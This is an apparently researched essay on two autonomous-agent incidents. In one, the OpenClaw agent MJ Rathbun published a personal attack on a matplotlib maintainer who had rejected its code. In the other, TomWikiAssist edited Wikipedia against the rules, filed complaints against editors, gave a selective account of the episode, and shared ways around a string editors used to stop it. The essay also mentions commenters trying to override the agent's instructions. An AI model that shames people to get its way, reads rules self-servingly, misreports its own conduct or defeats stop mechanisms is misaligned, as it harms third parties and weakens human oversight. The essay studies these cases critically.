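The agent described all this as discrimination, called Shambaugh a gatekeeper, and asked whether prejudice should decide who may contribute. In a 9 March interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that rejecting a class of people would be wrong and that people should be able to protest against it in such terms, but that the same standards cannot apply to "a machine playing a role". A simpler objection is that the policy kept no person out of matplotlib, because whoever ran the agent could still have learned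 how the change worked and submitted code as a human contributor.

### Did the agent try to force his hand?

Shambaugh wrote that an AI had "attempted to bully its way into your software by attacking my reputation", and described himself, in security jargon, as a "supply chain gatekeeper". Many other programs depend on matplotlib, so anyone who could frighten its maintainers into accepting a change could reach all of those programs. The change the AI proposed was harmless, but a later one might not be.

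The best evidence for his reading is the agent's next post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). The agent listed the attack under the heading "Counterattack" and described it as "a permanent public record". It included "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons it drew. Its next steps were to watch Shambaugh's reaction ("Monitor if Scott responds or doubles down") and to consider appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers "if the gatekeeping continues". It had also linked to the attack on the pull request, where the maintainers would see it.

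Other parts of the same post read more like revenge. The agent told itself to "Fight back", and planned to record future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". It did not offer to remove the attack if Shambaugh accepted the code, or threaten to publish more if he refused.

In his first post, Shambaugh also raised the subject of blackmail, comparing his experience with tests in which Anthropic's models threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. A blackmailer demands something in exchange for keeping quiet, but the agent published first, so Shambaugh had nothing to bargain over. By March he was describing the case to Weiss as "retaliatory" and "pretty sloppy".

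The text supports the narrower claim that the agent used public shaming both to punish Shambaugh and to press the project to change its decision. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short note linking to Shambaugh's post of the same name, Willison (2026) also saw an attempt to coerce him and thought it "significantly worse" than the AI Village's Christmas emails. None of this shows whether the agent or its operator came up with the idea.

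### The apology

Shambaugh replied on the pull request as if the agent could be reasoned with, writing, "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same." He called the post wholly inappropriate and said that such attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but he held off because the situation was new. He pointed out that the agent could have left a comment asking for an explanation, or read the existing comments on the issue, which would have shown why the project did not want an AI contribution there. He also asked AI agents to stay out of the debate about matplotlib's AI policy.

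The pull request drew 45 comments, according to *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, an article by Edwards and Orland that Ars Technica soon retracted because of false quotations. Some commenters tried to hijack the agent. One told it to ignore its instructions and become a 22-year-old motorcycle enthusiast from South Korea. A maintainer then locked the thread.

Within about a day of the attack, the agent published "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". It wrote that it had "crossed a line", and promised to apologise on the pull request, read projects' guidelines more carefully and write about the work instead of the people. But the post attacking the maintainer was still online when Mossdorf's report appeared.

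After apologizing, the agent carried on much as before. On 12 February Willison found it "still running riot across a whole set of open source projects" and blogging as it went. Shambaugh reported in his third post, about a week after the attack, that the agent was still trying to submit code to other projects. Those projects' maintainers had only the agent's word that it would behave differently. Shambaugh had told it that responsibility "rests on whoever deployed it", but at that point nobody had come forward as the operator. The operator later got in touch anonymously.

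### Should the maintainers have judged the code on its merits?

Many people who disliked the attack still thought the agent had a point about the code. One commenter on the pull request argued that users gain more from a better library than from one that reserves easy tasks for human contributors. *Misaligned PRs*, a blog post apparently by WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg, described the agent as "breaking containment" but added, "Personally, I probably would have accepted the original PR."

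The argument for judging contributions on merit is that a user's chart appears just as quickly whoever wrote the code, and a project that refuses a sound improvement makes its users wait for it. Open-source projects also have a tradition of accepting work from strangers based only on its quality.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the second post in his series, Shambaugh replied that the issue was mainly meant to give a new programmer a low-risk start on a real project, with maintainers on hand to help, rather than to get the improvement made. He had spent longer describing the change and measuring its effect than making it himself would have taken. In his view, that effort is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents".

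The agent's first post lists sensible lessons it had learned, including that mechanical replacements are dangerous. An OpenClaw agent can save such lessons in its files, but those files belong to an operator whom matplotlib's maintainers had never met. A human newcomer who learns the same lesson may stay and eventually review other people's code, which is what a volunteer project needs most.

The time reviewing takes is another reason to consider who wrote the code. Tim Hoffmann, another matplotlib maintainer, explained on the pull request that AI tools let people produce code with little effort, but people still have to review it by hand. Judging every submission on its merits would mean reviewing every one, and an agent can produce them faster than volunteers can read them. The agent's first attempt failed the project's tests, even though Shambaugh had described the task in detail. The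 agent fixed its mistake before anyone complained, so this review might have been quick.

Matt raised the separate question of whether a contributor can license AI-generated code to a project at all if nobody can hold copyright in it. A maintainer can't settle that by reading the code, however good the code is.

The maintainers did eventually consider the code on its merits and, after further discussion, decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth pursuing. "The code wouldn't have been merged anyway," Shambaugh wrote. A commenter called John objected that a human newcomer would have been annoyed to have their work refused, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the affair by rejecting the code for technical reasons.

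John's objection is partly fair. The issue offered a beginner a real improvement to make, but the improvement turned out not to be worth having. The maintainers concluded this only after the pull request was closed, so Shambaugh could not honestly have given it as his reason at the time. As another commenter pointed out, a newcomer in the same position would at least have had an explanation from the maintainers and some practice. It is also doubtful that a technical refusal would have prevented the attack, since nobody knows how the agent would have responded.

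When Golin proposed matplotlib's policy for NuttX, a contributor called Laczen found the ban on agents too strict and suggested wording that would let maintainers reject low-value submissions but still accept useful automated ones. Golin refused, because no human is involved at any stage when an agent writes and submits a pull request. By June 2026, matplotlib had softened the tone of its policy, changing the heading from "Restrictions on Generative AI Usage" to "Use of Generative AI". The new text begins by calling the tools potentially helpful and making each contribution "the responsibility of the contributor". That rule is still hard to apply to an agent with an unknown operator, because the maintainers cannot tell who is taking responsibility.

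### The effects on Shambaugh

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. Readers who came through his own post or the full GitHub thread were less likely to take the agent's side.

This was an impression, not a count, and people who comment may not be typical of people who read. The links may also have circulated among groups that already held different views about AI. Some of those who sided with the agent may have agreed with it about the code but rejected the personal attack, as Matt did. Still, the pattern is what you would expect if the post persuaded people who had seen only one side. Shambaugh did not think these readers were foolish. He called the post "well-crafted and emotionally compelling" and noted that nobody has time to check every claim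 they read.

He also spent hours that same day drafting his first reply, hoping to get an accurate account in front of people before the agent's version spread. He explained in his third post on The Shamblog that he was unusually well prepared. He had removed his details from data brokers' lists and frozen his credit reports. He had also used AI coding agents and had been following OpenClaw, so he recognised the author as software and did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come to hurt him. Someone without that knowledge could have been much more frightened.

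A month later he told Weiss the attack "didn't bother me personally", and that he was more excited than before about working on matplotlib. He was concerned about people who might read the post and believe it, and about what would happen when others used such tools deliberately. He also said he did not consider the post libellous, although he had called it defamatory in February.

One of his worries was that other AI systems would read the post. He imagined an employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application and getting back a report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. There is no evidence that this has happened, but Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, has misdescribed the agent's apology. Its entry, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, describes the apology as a personal post about coming to terms with matplotlib's design, rates it 5 out of 100 for importance and says it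 has "no relevance to AI safety". The entry looks as if a program wrote it by guessing the apology's contents from the title.

### The false quotations in Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published Edwards and Orland's article about the attack. It quoted several sentences, supposedly from Shambaugh's blog, that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that online communities would "need tools and norms to address that reality". Nobody from Ars Technica had contacted him. The invented quotations were bland and fairly close to his real views, so readers had little reason to suspect them.

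Shambaugh guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up because his blog blocks AI tools. *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, by Dupré, details the explanation given by Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter. Edwards said he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post with an experimental AI tool. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into the article as quotation. Edwards took full responsibility and said Orland had no part in the error.

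According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the site removed the article later that Friday. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts the removal two days later, but a message an Ars Technica staff member posted on Friday afternoon supports the earlier date. That Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), which called the false quotations "a serious failure of our standards". Fisher also said the site had apologised to Shambaugh. By 28 February, Edwards no longer worked there. The site promised readers a guide to its use of AI, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists an Ars Technica page titled "Our newsroom AI policy".

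Ars Technica retracted the story with a brief statement that it "did not meet our standards", which led some readers to think that the attack itself had not happened as reported. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the full text and state exactly what had been wrong with it.

Even so, Shambaugh saw the site's response as an example of accountability working. More than 1,300 people commented on its statement, and they knew which organisation to blame and which rule it had broken. Ars Technica had a reputation to lose, so it had reason to correct the record quickly. The agent's post had done Shambaugh more harm. The agent had apologised to him, but he did not know whom else to ask for a correction.

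## Who was behind the post, and how much the agent did alone

Six days after the attack, MJ Rathbun's operator anonymously published an explanation on the agent's blog. Shambaugh had invited the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, as long as they proved that they controlled one of the agent's accounts. The post was good evidence of that control, but outsiders could not check the rest of the explanation.

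### The operator's statement

The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to The Shamblog, the operator told the agent to find bugs in science projects, fix them and open pull requests. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own files. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did.

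The agent worked from standing instructions. The operator had it schedule jobs for almost everything, including checking GitHub for mentions of its name and responding to comments, and told it to manage those jobs itself. They also told it to build a website and blog there often, including about its dealings on GitHub. They wanted to follow its work by reading the blog instead of getting messages, so they would normally learn about a post only once it was public.

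The operator's own messages were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack, telling the agent what to write or reading the post before it went up. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the same denials. After the agent passed on the angry reaction to its post, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional".

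Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, noticed that the virtual machine protected the operator's data from the agent but did not protect the maintainers. The operator conceded that the agent's contributions would take up maintainers' time and might waste it. "At worst," the operator wrote, "maintainers can close the PR and block the account." The attack came after Shambaugh had closed the pull request.

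In the statement, the operator apologized to Shambaugh "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you", although he had already described the harm in detail, and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh guesses that the operator saw the story spreading and was too curious to end the experiment. He asked the operator to stop the agent and GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

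### How the agent's SOUL.md differed from the default

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, its file of personality and rules. The default version from around that time survives in *soul.rs*, a file in the related program RustyClaw. RustyClaw's developers modelled the file on OpenClaw's and added a section on learning. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers users a "Molty prompt" to paste into their agent, which then rewrites its own SOUL.md to be less bland.

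| Subject | Default file | MJ Rathbun's file | Molty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone" | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | No change |
| Filler phrases | Skip them and help | "Just fucking answer" | Never use them; "Just answer" |
| Opinions | The agent may disagree and have preferences | "Have strong opinions" and stop hedging | Nearly the same as Rathbun's |
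| Conflict | Nothing | "Don't stand down"; resist bullying by humans or AI | Nothing |
| Finding things out | Read and search before asking | The same, with swearing | No change |
| Length | Concise or thorough, as needed | "Brevity is mandatory" | The same as Rathbun's |
| Criticism | Nothing | "Call things out" | Nearly the same as Rathbun's |
| Jokes and swearing | Nothing | Both encouraged | Nearly the same as Rathbun's |
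| Free speech | Nothing | "Champion Free Speech", with a reference to the US First Amendment | Nothing |
| Public actions | Take care, and ask when in doubt | Nothing | Delete any rule fit for "an employee handbook" |
| Access to the user's life | Behave like a guest | Nothing | As above |
| Messages to others | No half-finished replies; the agent is not the user's voice | Nothing | As above |
| Remaining limits | Keep private things private | "Don't be an asshole", leak nothing private, and "Everything else is fair game" | No change |
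| General manner | An assistant people would want to talk to | A coding agent that is "good and perfect" | An assistant to talk to at 2 am |
| Editing the file | Allowed, but tell the user | The same | No change |

No line in MJ Rathbun's file told it to attack anyone, but several could have pushed the model towards doing so. An agent told that it is a god of programming has a reason to treat a refusal as the other person's mistake. "Don't stand down" comes with a warning against people who "bully or intimidate", which the agent could have applied to a maintainer routinely closing a pull request. The free-speech line may have encouraged it to answer in public. The line on criticism originally concerned the user, since the Molty prompt lets the agent speak up when the user is "about to do something dumb", but MJ Rathbun directed the same bluntness at a stranger.

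The missing lines may have mattered as much. The agent's file lacked the default cautions about public actions, and its operator had told it not to ask, so it had little reason to check before publishing.

The file does not explain everything, though. The agent ignored the rule on brevity when it wrote 1,100 words about Shambaugh, and the post seems to have broken the rule "Don't be an asshole". The agent may not have followed the file's other instructions closely either. To measure the effect of those instructions, somebody would have to give the same refusal to many copies of the agent, some with the default file and some with the altered one. That would be difficult because the operator has not said which model wrote the post.

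It is also unclear who wrote the file. Shambaugh thinks some of its lines read like a person's writing and others like a model's, so either the operator wrote most of it or the agent changed it bit by bit. The Molty prompt suggests a third explanation. Its lines on opinions, brevity, humour, criticism and swearing match MJ Rathbun's almost word for word, so the operator may have pasted in the prompt and let the agent rewrite the file. Following the prompt's instruction to delete anything that sounded corporate, the agent could then have removed the cautions about public actions. This is possible only if the prompt was circulating by February 2026. If OpenClaw wrote it later, the two texts may both derive from something older.

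The lines on standing firm and on free speech appear in neither the default nor the Molty prompt. In a passage that a reader quoted on Hacker News, the operator said they could not tell when those two lines had entered the file. They suspected the lines came from "configuration drift" after they connected the agent to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. But the free-speech line contains the misspelling "1st ammendment", and language models seldom misspell common words. A person probably typed it, unless the agent copied it from somewhere. The file also contained an instruction to tell the user about any change to it, so if the agent added the lines, either it broke that rule or the operator overlooked the report. The agent itself seemed unsure who wrote the file, saying "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

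### The evidence on who wanted the attack

Shambaugh asked his readers for help analysing the agent's activity, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract it from GitHub. According to The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch and the apology later in it. No person could have kept that up alone, so software was almost certainly running the account. However, the pattern would look the same if the operator had prompted the attack by typing a single instruction in the eighth hour.

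The speed of the response also doesn't settle whether a person was involved. DeepakNess reports in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* that the agent commented about 30 minutes after Shambaugh closed the pull request. A person would have had very little time to research a stranger's record and write 1,100 words, but plenty of time to tell an agent to do it. Half an hour was also OpenClaw's default interval for check-ins, so the agent could have found the refusal during a routine check without anyone's help.

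The post's style suggests that a model wrote it. It has the headings, bold type and short leading questions typical of AI-generated text, while the operator's statement is rambling and has spelling mistakes. Shambaugh also found that the operator's apostrophes are curly, as a word processor makes them, and the agent's are straight. This is good evidence that a model wrote the sentences, but it would have used the same style if a person had asked it for the post.

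Some of the evidence supporting the operator's story is not fully independent, because the operator controlled the agent and its accounts and could have arranged it. The agent published a description of its own configuration, and the SOUL.md in it matches the operator's version except that it lacks the last few lines. The agent also commented on GitHub that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack.

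In his post on the statement, Shambaugh gave his own odds for three possibilities.

| Possibility | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The continuous activity, the speed, a blog and posting tools already in place, the lack of further attacks, and the operator's denials |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days, could have messaged the agent at any time and may have wanted attention |
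| A person wrote the post, or had a chatbot write it, and posed as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook |

For the third possibility, he cited an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He also considered a financial motive, because somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, but he thought it more likely that outsiders had created the coin.

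Sceptics doubt that the agent acted alone. A Hacker News commenter who had found that OpenClaw needed constant prodding thought a slighted human had most likely told the AI to write the post. The laboratory study of OpenClaw agents also found that they rarely acted without detailed instructions. A reader called "ag" argued on The Shamblog that the safeguards in commercial models would not have prevented this, because the operator could have asked for "an emotional response arguing against discrimination" without requesting a smear.

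Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied a Developer*, written before the operator came forward, pointed to an earlier entry on the agent's blog. The entry, "Today's Topic", was a template with blanks for a "key insight" and an "interesting finding". Gizmodo inferred that somebody had directed the agent to write overexcited posts, and that a careless person was therefore responsible. The operator later confirmed telling the agent to blog frequently. But the template was for describing what the agent had learned that day and included nothing about criticising people, so it is weak evidence that anyone ordered the post about the developer.

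Shambaugh's 5% seems about right, since a person posing as an agent would have had to keep up the act for 59 hours. The split between 75% and 20% is much less certain. Nearly everything observable from outside fits both versions, so choosing between them depends mainly on the operator's word and the lack of an obvious motive. The operator had every reason to play down their part. But MJ Rathbun also had more encouragement to act than the agents in the laboratory, because it had scheduled jobs, a blog to fill and orders to answer comments without asking. That makes an attack nobody specifically requested plausible, though it would still have followed from the operator's instructions to respond and to write about the agent's dealings on GitHub.

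### The records that would settle it

OpenClaw keeps transcripts on the operator's machine, and those for 10 and 11 February would show every message the operator sent before the attack. Earlier copies of SOUL.md would show when each line was added, which is why Shambaugh asked for the file's history. Both are probably gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and a rented server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable".

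The companies whose models the agent used may have the best remaining evidence. SOUL.md is sent to the model with every turn, so the request that produced the attack would contain the file as it stood that day and probably the operator's latest messages in that session. But a scheduled job can run in a separate session, so the request might not include an order given in another one. An outsider would also have to work out which company handled the request, and that company might not have kept the text. GitHub's records would be more useful for finding the operator than for learning what they had told the agent.

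### Whether autonomy changes responsibility

Shambaugh has argued from early on that who was behind the post matters little to the person attacked. If the operator ordered it, anyone can now harass strangers easily and without leaving a trace. If the agent came up with it, badly supervised agents can do the same by accident, and such accidents show others how to do it on purpose. The reader "ag" strongly disagreed, arguing that it is very important who did it because people who use AI to hurt others can pass off deliberate acts as innocent errors they are working to fix.

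Both have a point. The post did the same damage to Shambaugh's name whoever thought of it, but ordering a smear is worse than carelessly allowing one, and the two call for different remedies. Requiring a person to approve each post would stop most careless operators but not a malicious one. The difference matters to Shambaugh too. In his first response to the statement, on Hacker News, he wrote that an attack with minimal prompting would be a worse scenario than a deliberate one, because it would mean that ordinary drift in an agent's personality was enough to cause it.

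The operator is at least partly responsible in every likely version of events. By their own account, they gave the agent a public blog, told it to answer critics without asking first, and ran it under a file with no caution about public statements. They also knew about the post soon afterwards, because the agent reported the reaction to it. They then let the attack stay online and let the agent keep submitting code to other projects, and they are responsible for that however the post came to be written.

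The agent defended its operator in a GitHub comment that The Shamblog reproduces. It argued that people were wrong to compare an operator to an employer, because an employer can retrain or dismiss someone who misbehaves, while an operator can do little to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". It added that a boss who corrects an employee afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand.

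That last claim is backwards, since a boss who gave no warning would normally deserve more blame. The rest is factually wrong. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions, take away its accounts, require approval for every post or switch it off, and no employer has that much control over an employee. MJ Rathbun's operator eventually deleted the whole machine. The agent also seemed to misidentify its operator, writing that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", its own name and account, had deployed it. Shambaugh advised against reading much into the comment.

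Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), compared AI to a typewriter, which cannot take responsibility for anything. He is right that the blame falls on the person using it, but unlike a typist, this operator may not have chosen any of the words. A computer science professor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed for *No One to Blame* compared AI to a dog, because if a dog bites you, you sue its owner.

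### Testing the claim that nobody can answer for it

In this August 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues use the matplotlib case to argue that some failures of accountability are "constitutive". They mean that these failures are built into the arrangement of people, software and institutions, and that no amount of effort can overcome them while that arrangement lasts. This view is more pessimistic than that of most writing on the subject, which treats failures of accountability as obstacles that better records or rules could remove.

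They started with seven conditions from two papers, then refined the list against 13 more papers until they had 19. Going back to 27 interviews with AI professionals, recorded for a broader project, brought the total to 20. They then turned each condition into a question and answered all 20 for OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis. They found 17 conditions present. The other three were people deferring too readily to the system, people arguing that AI is too complex to govern, and pressure for profit.

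The figure of 17 is less informative than it sounds. Some of the conditions hold for any AI system. Software is not a natural person, for example, and cannot learn from punishment. Others concern the OpenClaw project and have little to do with one person's copy of it. Nguyen and colleagues count the lack of a designated owner among hundreds of contributors, but MJ Rathbun had an operator who made the decisions. They also count the lack of a central "kill switch", although the operator could stop this agent and did.

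Another condition is that the agent went from pull request to published attack faster than any human could intervene. It could do so only because the operator had chosen not to require approval. If an agent has to wait for a person's approval before it publishes, its speed doesn't prevent oversight.

Nguyen and colleagues may also have missed a condition. They found no public evidence that anyone had argued the system was beyond control, but the agent had argued something very close to that in its comment about operators, which Shambaugh published in February. The study's definition may not cover arguments by the agent itself, however.

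Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one case, and that a high score was likely because they chose what they consider the most autonomous publicly documented system. They report a condition as "not detected", never as absent, because they could easily have missed something by relying on three public sources. Their argument is also milder than their headline. They place the conditions on a scale and think that new rules or a different division of liability could overcome most of them. Only a few, such as software's inability to feel remorse, cannot be remedied, and those matter only if somebody tries to hold the software itself to account.

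### Did the agent pass as human?

One of the 17 conditions is that people could not clearly tell the agent from a human. Nguyen and colleagues describe a "human-passing identity" spread over GitHub, a blog and the social network X.

The GitHub profile gives this some support. In a copy from 12 February, *MJ Rathbun (crabby rathbun)* describes a "Scientific Coder" and lists specialities, preferred programming languages and a daily fact about crustaceans. Nothing on the page identifies the account as an AI's. The clearest hint is a copy of OpenClaw's code in the list of projects, which a human programmer might also have. A maintainer who looked only at this page could well have taken MJ Rathbun for an eccentric person.

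Shambaugh had identified the agent as an AI from its website before he closed the pull request. The agent then complained of prejudice against AI in its post attacking him, so readers could also tell that the author was an AI.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the human identity came from OpenClaw's default settings and was not the operator's deliberate disguise. They cite the default line about "becoming someone", but in MJ Rathbun's published file, the words about being important and a god of programming had replaced that line. The operator had also given the agent its own accounts and told it to set up a personal website. It is unknown who picked the name and photograph, but the defaults cannot explain the whole persona.

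Their more important point holds despite these objections. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with software but could not find out whose it was, and labelling agents as AI would not have given him that person's name.

### Would strict liability be an answer?

Under strict liability, a person has to pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody can prove they were at fault. If the law applied this to operators, Shambaugh would not need to show whether the operator ordered the attack or failed to prevent it, so the deleted transcripts would matter much less. The operator could not avoid liability by saying they did not know why the agent had done it. Shambaugh would still have to show that the post was a legal wrong.

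Nguyen and colleagues mention this option, but say that making humans liable "regardless of fault" would only relocate accountability or contain the problem. But a person in Shambaugh's position needs accountability to move from the software to the operator. Nguyen and colleagues could reply that such a law changes the arrangement, and that their claim covers only arrangements that stay the same. That reply would make their claim hard to refute but also less alarming, because a legislature could change the arrangement without any advance in AI.

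However, a rule about who pays does not identify the operator, and it might even make operators more careful to hide. The operator also may not have the money to pay. One commenter on Hacker News imagined suing a teenager with three dollars for a billion dollars' worth of damage. Payment is also only part of accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires explanations and answers too. MJ Rathbun's operator did explain, but chose what to disclose and left out the six days.

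The operator had some reason to fear being named. Several people on Hacker News expected death threats and defended the anonymity for that reason, while others thought an apology meant little without a name. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. One commenter proposed that the operator could give their name only to Shambaugh, in private. That would have given him a named person to question and ask for a correction, but the operator stayed anonymous to him too.

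## The agent blocked from Wikipedia that complained about its editors

MJ Rathbun's operator never gave a name. In March 2026, an agent called Tom told Wikipedia's editors its operator's full name within days of getting caught, which created different problems. Tom edited the English-language Wikipedia through an account called TomWikiAssist. Most of the dispute took place on the account's talk page, where other editors could leave messages and question its conduct.

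### From the first edits to the block

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an article in a newsletter about Wikipedia, gives the fullest account of the events and their order. The agent began editing on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March. It created several articles, including one about Long Bets, a site where people make public wagers about the distant future. It also claimed to have written the articles on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a written set of principles, and on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. The Wikipedian found the Long Bets article good enough to pass a casual check but not an expert's.

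Volunteers accepted some of the edits at first, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). But volunteers check every new article, and on 6 March they flagged one of the agent's as AI-generated. The agent soon admitted that it was an AI, built with Claude and running on OpenClaw. It added a notice saying so to its user page, where it also wrote that it took responsibility for checking its facts and sources. According to IBTimes UK, the agent claimed to check its citations against academic databases such as Crossref. That would catch invented references, a common fault in AI-written articles, but it wouldn't show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

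The agent had broken two rules. English Wikipedia already prohibited using language models to write new articles from scratch, and it required automated accounts to get approval before editing. One editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude models stop responding, and the agent went quiet. Another editor, who uses the name Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account indefinitely for running an unapproved bot.

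The Wikipedian doesn't give an exact date for the block. It was probably 6 March or very soon after, because the agent returned to its talk page several days later and had lost access to that page too by 12 March.

### The complaint against an editor

Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages, so that they can appeal. A few days after the block, Chaotic Enby asked there what the agent's purpose had been, in case it was still running. The agent answered at length the next day and named the person it said operated it. An editor posted the string again, but this time the agent kept going.

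It then added a section to its talk page with "Conduct concerns" in the title, accusing an editor of breaking three Wikipedia policies. It said the editor was uncivil for calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot. It called the use of the string harassment, and argued that asking who its operator was was a personal attack on a private individual. The block prevented it from complaining at the noticeboard where administrators deal with disputes, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file the complaint. An administrator responded by removing its access to the talk page.

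The personal-attack charge was weak, because the agent had already given the operator's name unprompted, according to The Wikipedian. The harassment charge depended on the agent having a right to take part in the discussion, which was doubtful for an unapproved bot that an administrator had blocked. "Clanker" was rude, but Wikipedia's civility rules exist to help people work together.

A complaint like this can still harm the person it names. If someone had taken it to the noticeboard, a volunteer would have had to defend their conduct before administrators who could block them. The agent risked much less because it was already blocked. But its complaint cited published rules and appeared on the same page as the events it described, so readers could check it. That made it much less harmful than the post attacking the matplotlib maintainer.

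### What the agent published elsewhere

On 12 March the agent gave its version of events in *The Interrogation*, a post on its own blog (TomWikiAssist, 2026). It accepted the block as "Fair" but objected that editors had then barely discussed its edits and had instead asked who ran it and whether there was a human behind it. It described the string as an attempt to manipulate its responses.

The agent named two editors by username in its post. It was mild about Chaotic Enby, writing that this editor seemed to want a human to hold responsible and that this was reasonable. It was harsher about the other editor, who it said had posted the string twice, asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, and sent an email asking, "Is this Bryan?" It called the framing of one of that editor's questions hostile but conceded that the question was fair. Unlike MJ Rathbun, the agent did not present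 research into either editor's past or claim to know their secret thoughts.

The Wikipedian noticed that the post left out the conduct complaint. Without it, readers can't tell what the agent had been doing when it lost its talk page, and the administrator's decision looks arbitrary. The agent also claimed that the string had no effect on it, although it had stopped responding the first time an editor used the string. It called its operator "Bryan" without mentioning that it had given editors his full name. It also didn't mention the rule against AI-written articles, which applied however good the sources were. That helps explain why editors had little to say about the edits themselves.

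The agent was more critical of itself the next day, in *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed* (tom, 2026). In February it had written about the matplotlib case and come up with safeguards against doing something similar: a 48-hour wait, human review before significant actions and a policy on names. In the new post it admitted it had known that a bot account needed approval to edit on its own. It had used an ordinary user account instead, reasoning that the requirement didn't apply to those, and it recognised that this interpretation was also the one "that let me keep editing".

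This is a damaging admission, though a model's later explanation of its behaviour may not accurately describe what caused it. The agent also wrote in the post that it had been editing "for weeks". This is doubtful, because The Wikipedian's dates allow only about one week of editing before the block, unless the agent had previously used another account.

Some press coverage made the agent sound angrier than it was. In its 13 March post, the agent said there had been "no triggering event" when explaining why its safeguards against angry reactions had not stopped it from breaking the approval rule. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes the remark as a complaint from the 12 March post.

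Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent waited 48 hours before publishing its complaint about the block. Waiting may prevent a hasty post, but it doesn't bring in anyone with a different view of the dispute. Human review would have been a better safeguard, but by the agent's account, its operator had not reviewed its Wikipedia edits before they went live.

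The agent also posted about the string on the agents' network Moltbook. According to Malwarebytes, it explained how it had found the problem and suggested ways around it. If other agents followed the advice, editors and other strangers would lose one of the few ways they had to stop an agent without finding its operator.

### Why an agent's word is weak evidence of its operator

Many Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, and the site forbids revealing an editor's identity without their consent. It is unclear how this rule applies when an agent names its own operator. If the agent was only a tool, the operator had in effect revealed his own name through an account he controlled, but if it counted as a separate contributor, it had named someone who may not have consented. Editors who wanted to question the operator also had to consider whether repeating the name would break the rule, and they did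 not yet know whether the name was correct.

A language model has no independent way of knowing who runs it. It may find a name in its instructions or memory files, but whoever controls those files can put any name in them. A malicious operator could enter an enemy's name to blame them for the agent's behaviour. The model might also make up a name, or confuse its operator with someone mentioned elsewhere in its files. MJ Rathbun once named itself as the person who had deployed it.

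TomWikiAssist told Wikipedia's editors that it ran on OpenClaw, but signed its 13 March post as an agent running on NanoClaw, a different framework. The operator may have switched frameworks in between, or one of the statements may have been false. Some editors doubted that the account was an agent. One argued that this made no practical difference, because they would have to treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way.

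Better evidence of who ran the agent came when the operator spoke to journalists. Gizmodo, citing 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, identifies him as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI-based financial software. Jacobs discussed his decisions openly, whereas someone wrongly named would have had good reason to deny involvement. The agent therefore appears to have named its operator correctly, but the editors could not have relied on its claim when it first gave the name. Some people have proposed verified identities for agents, which would give editors more reliable evidence.

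### How much Jacobs directed

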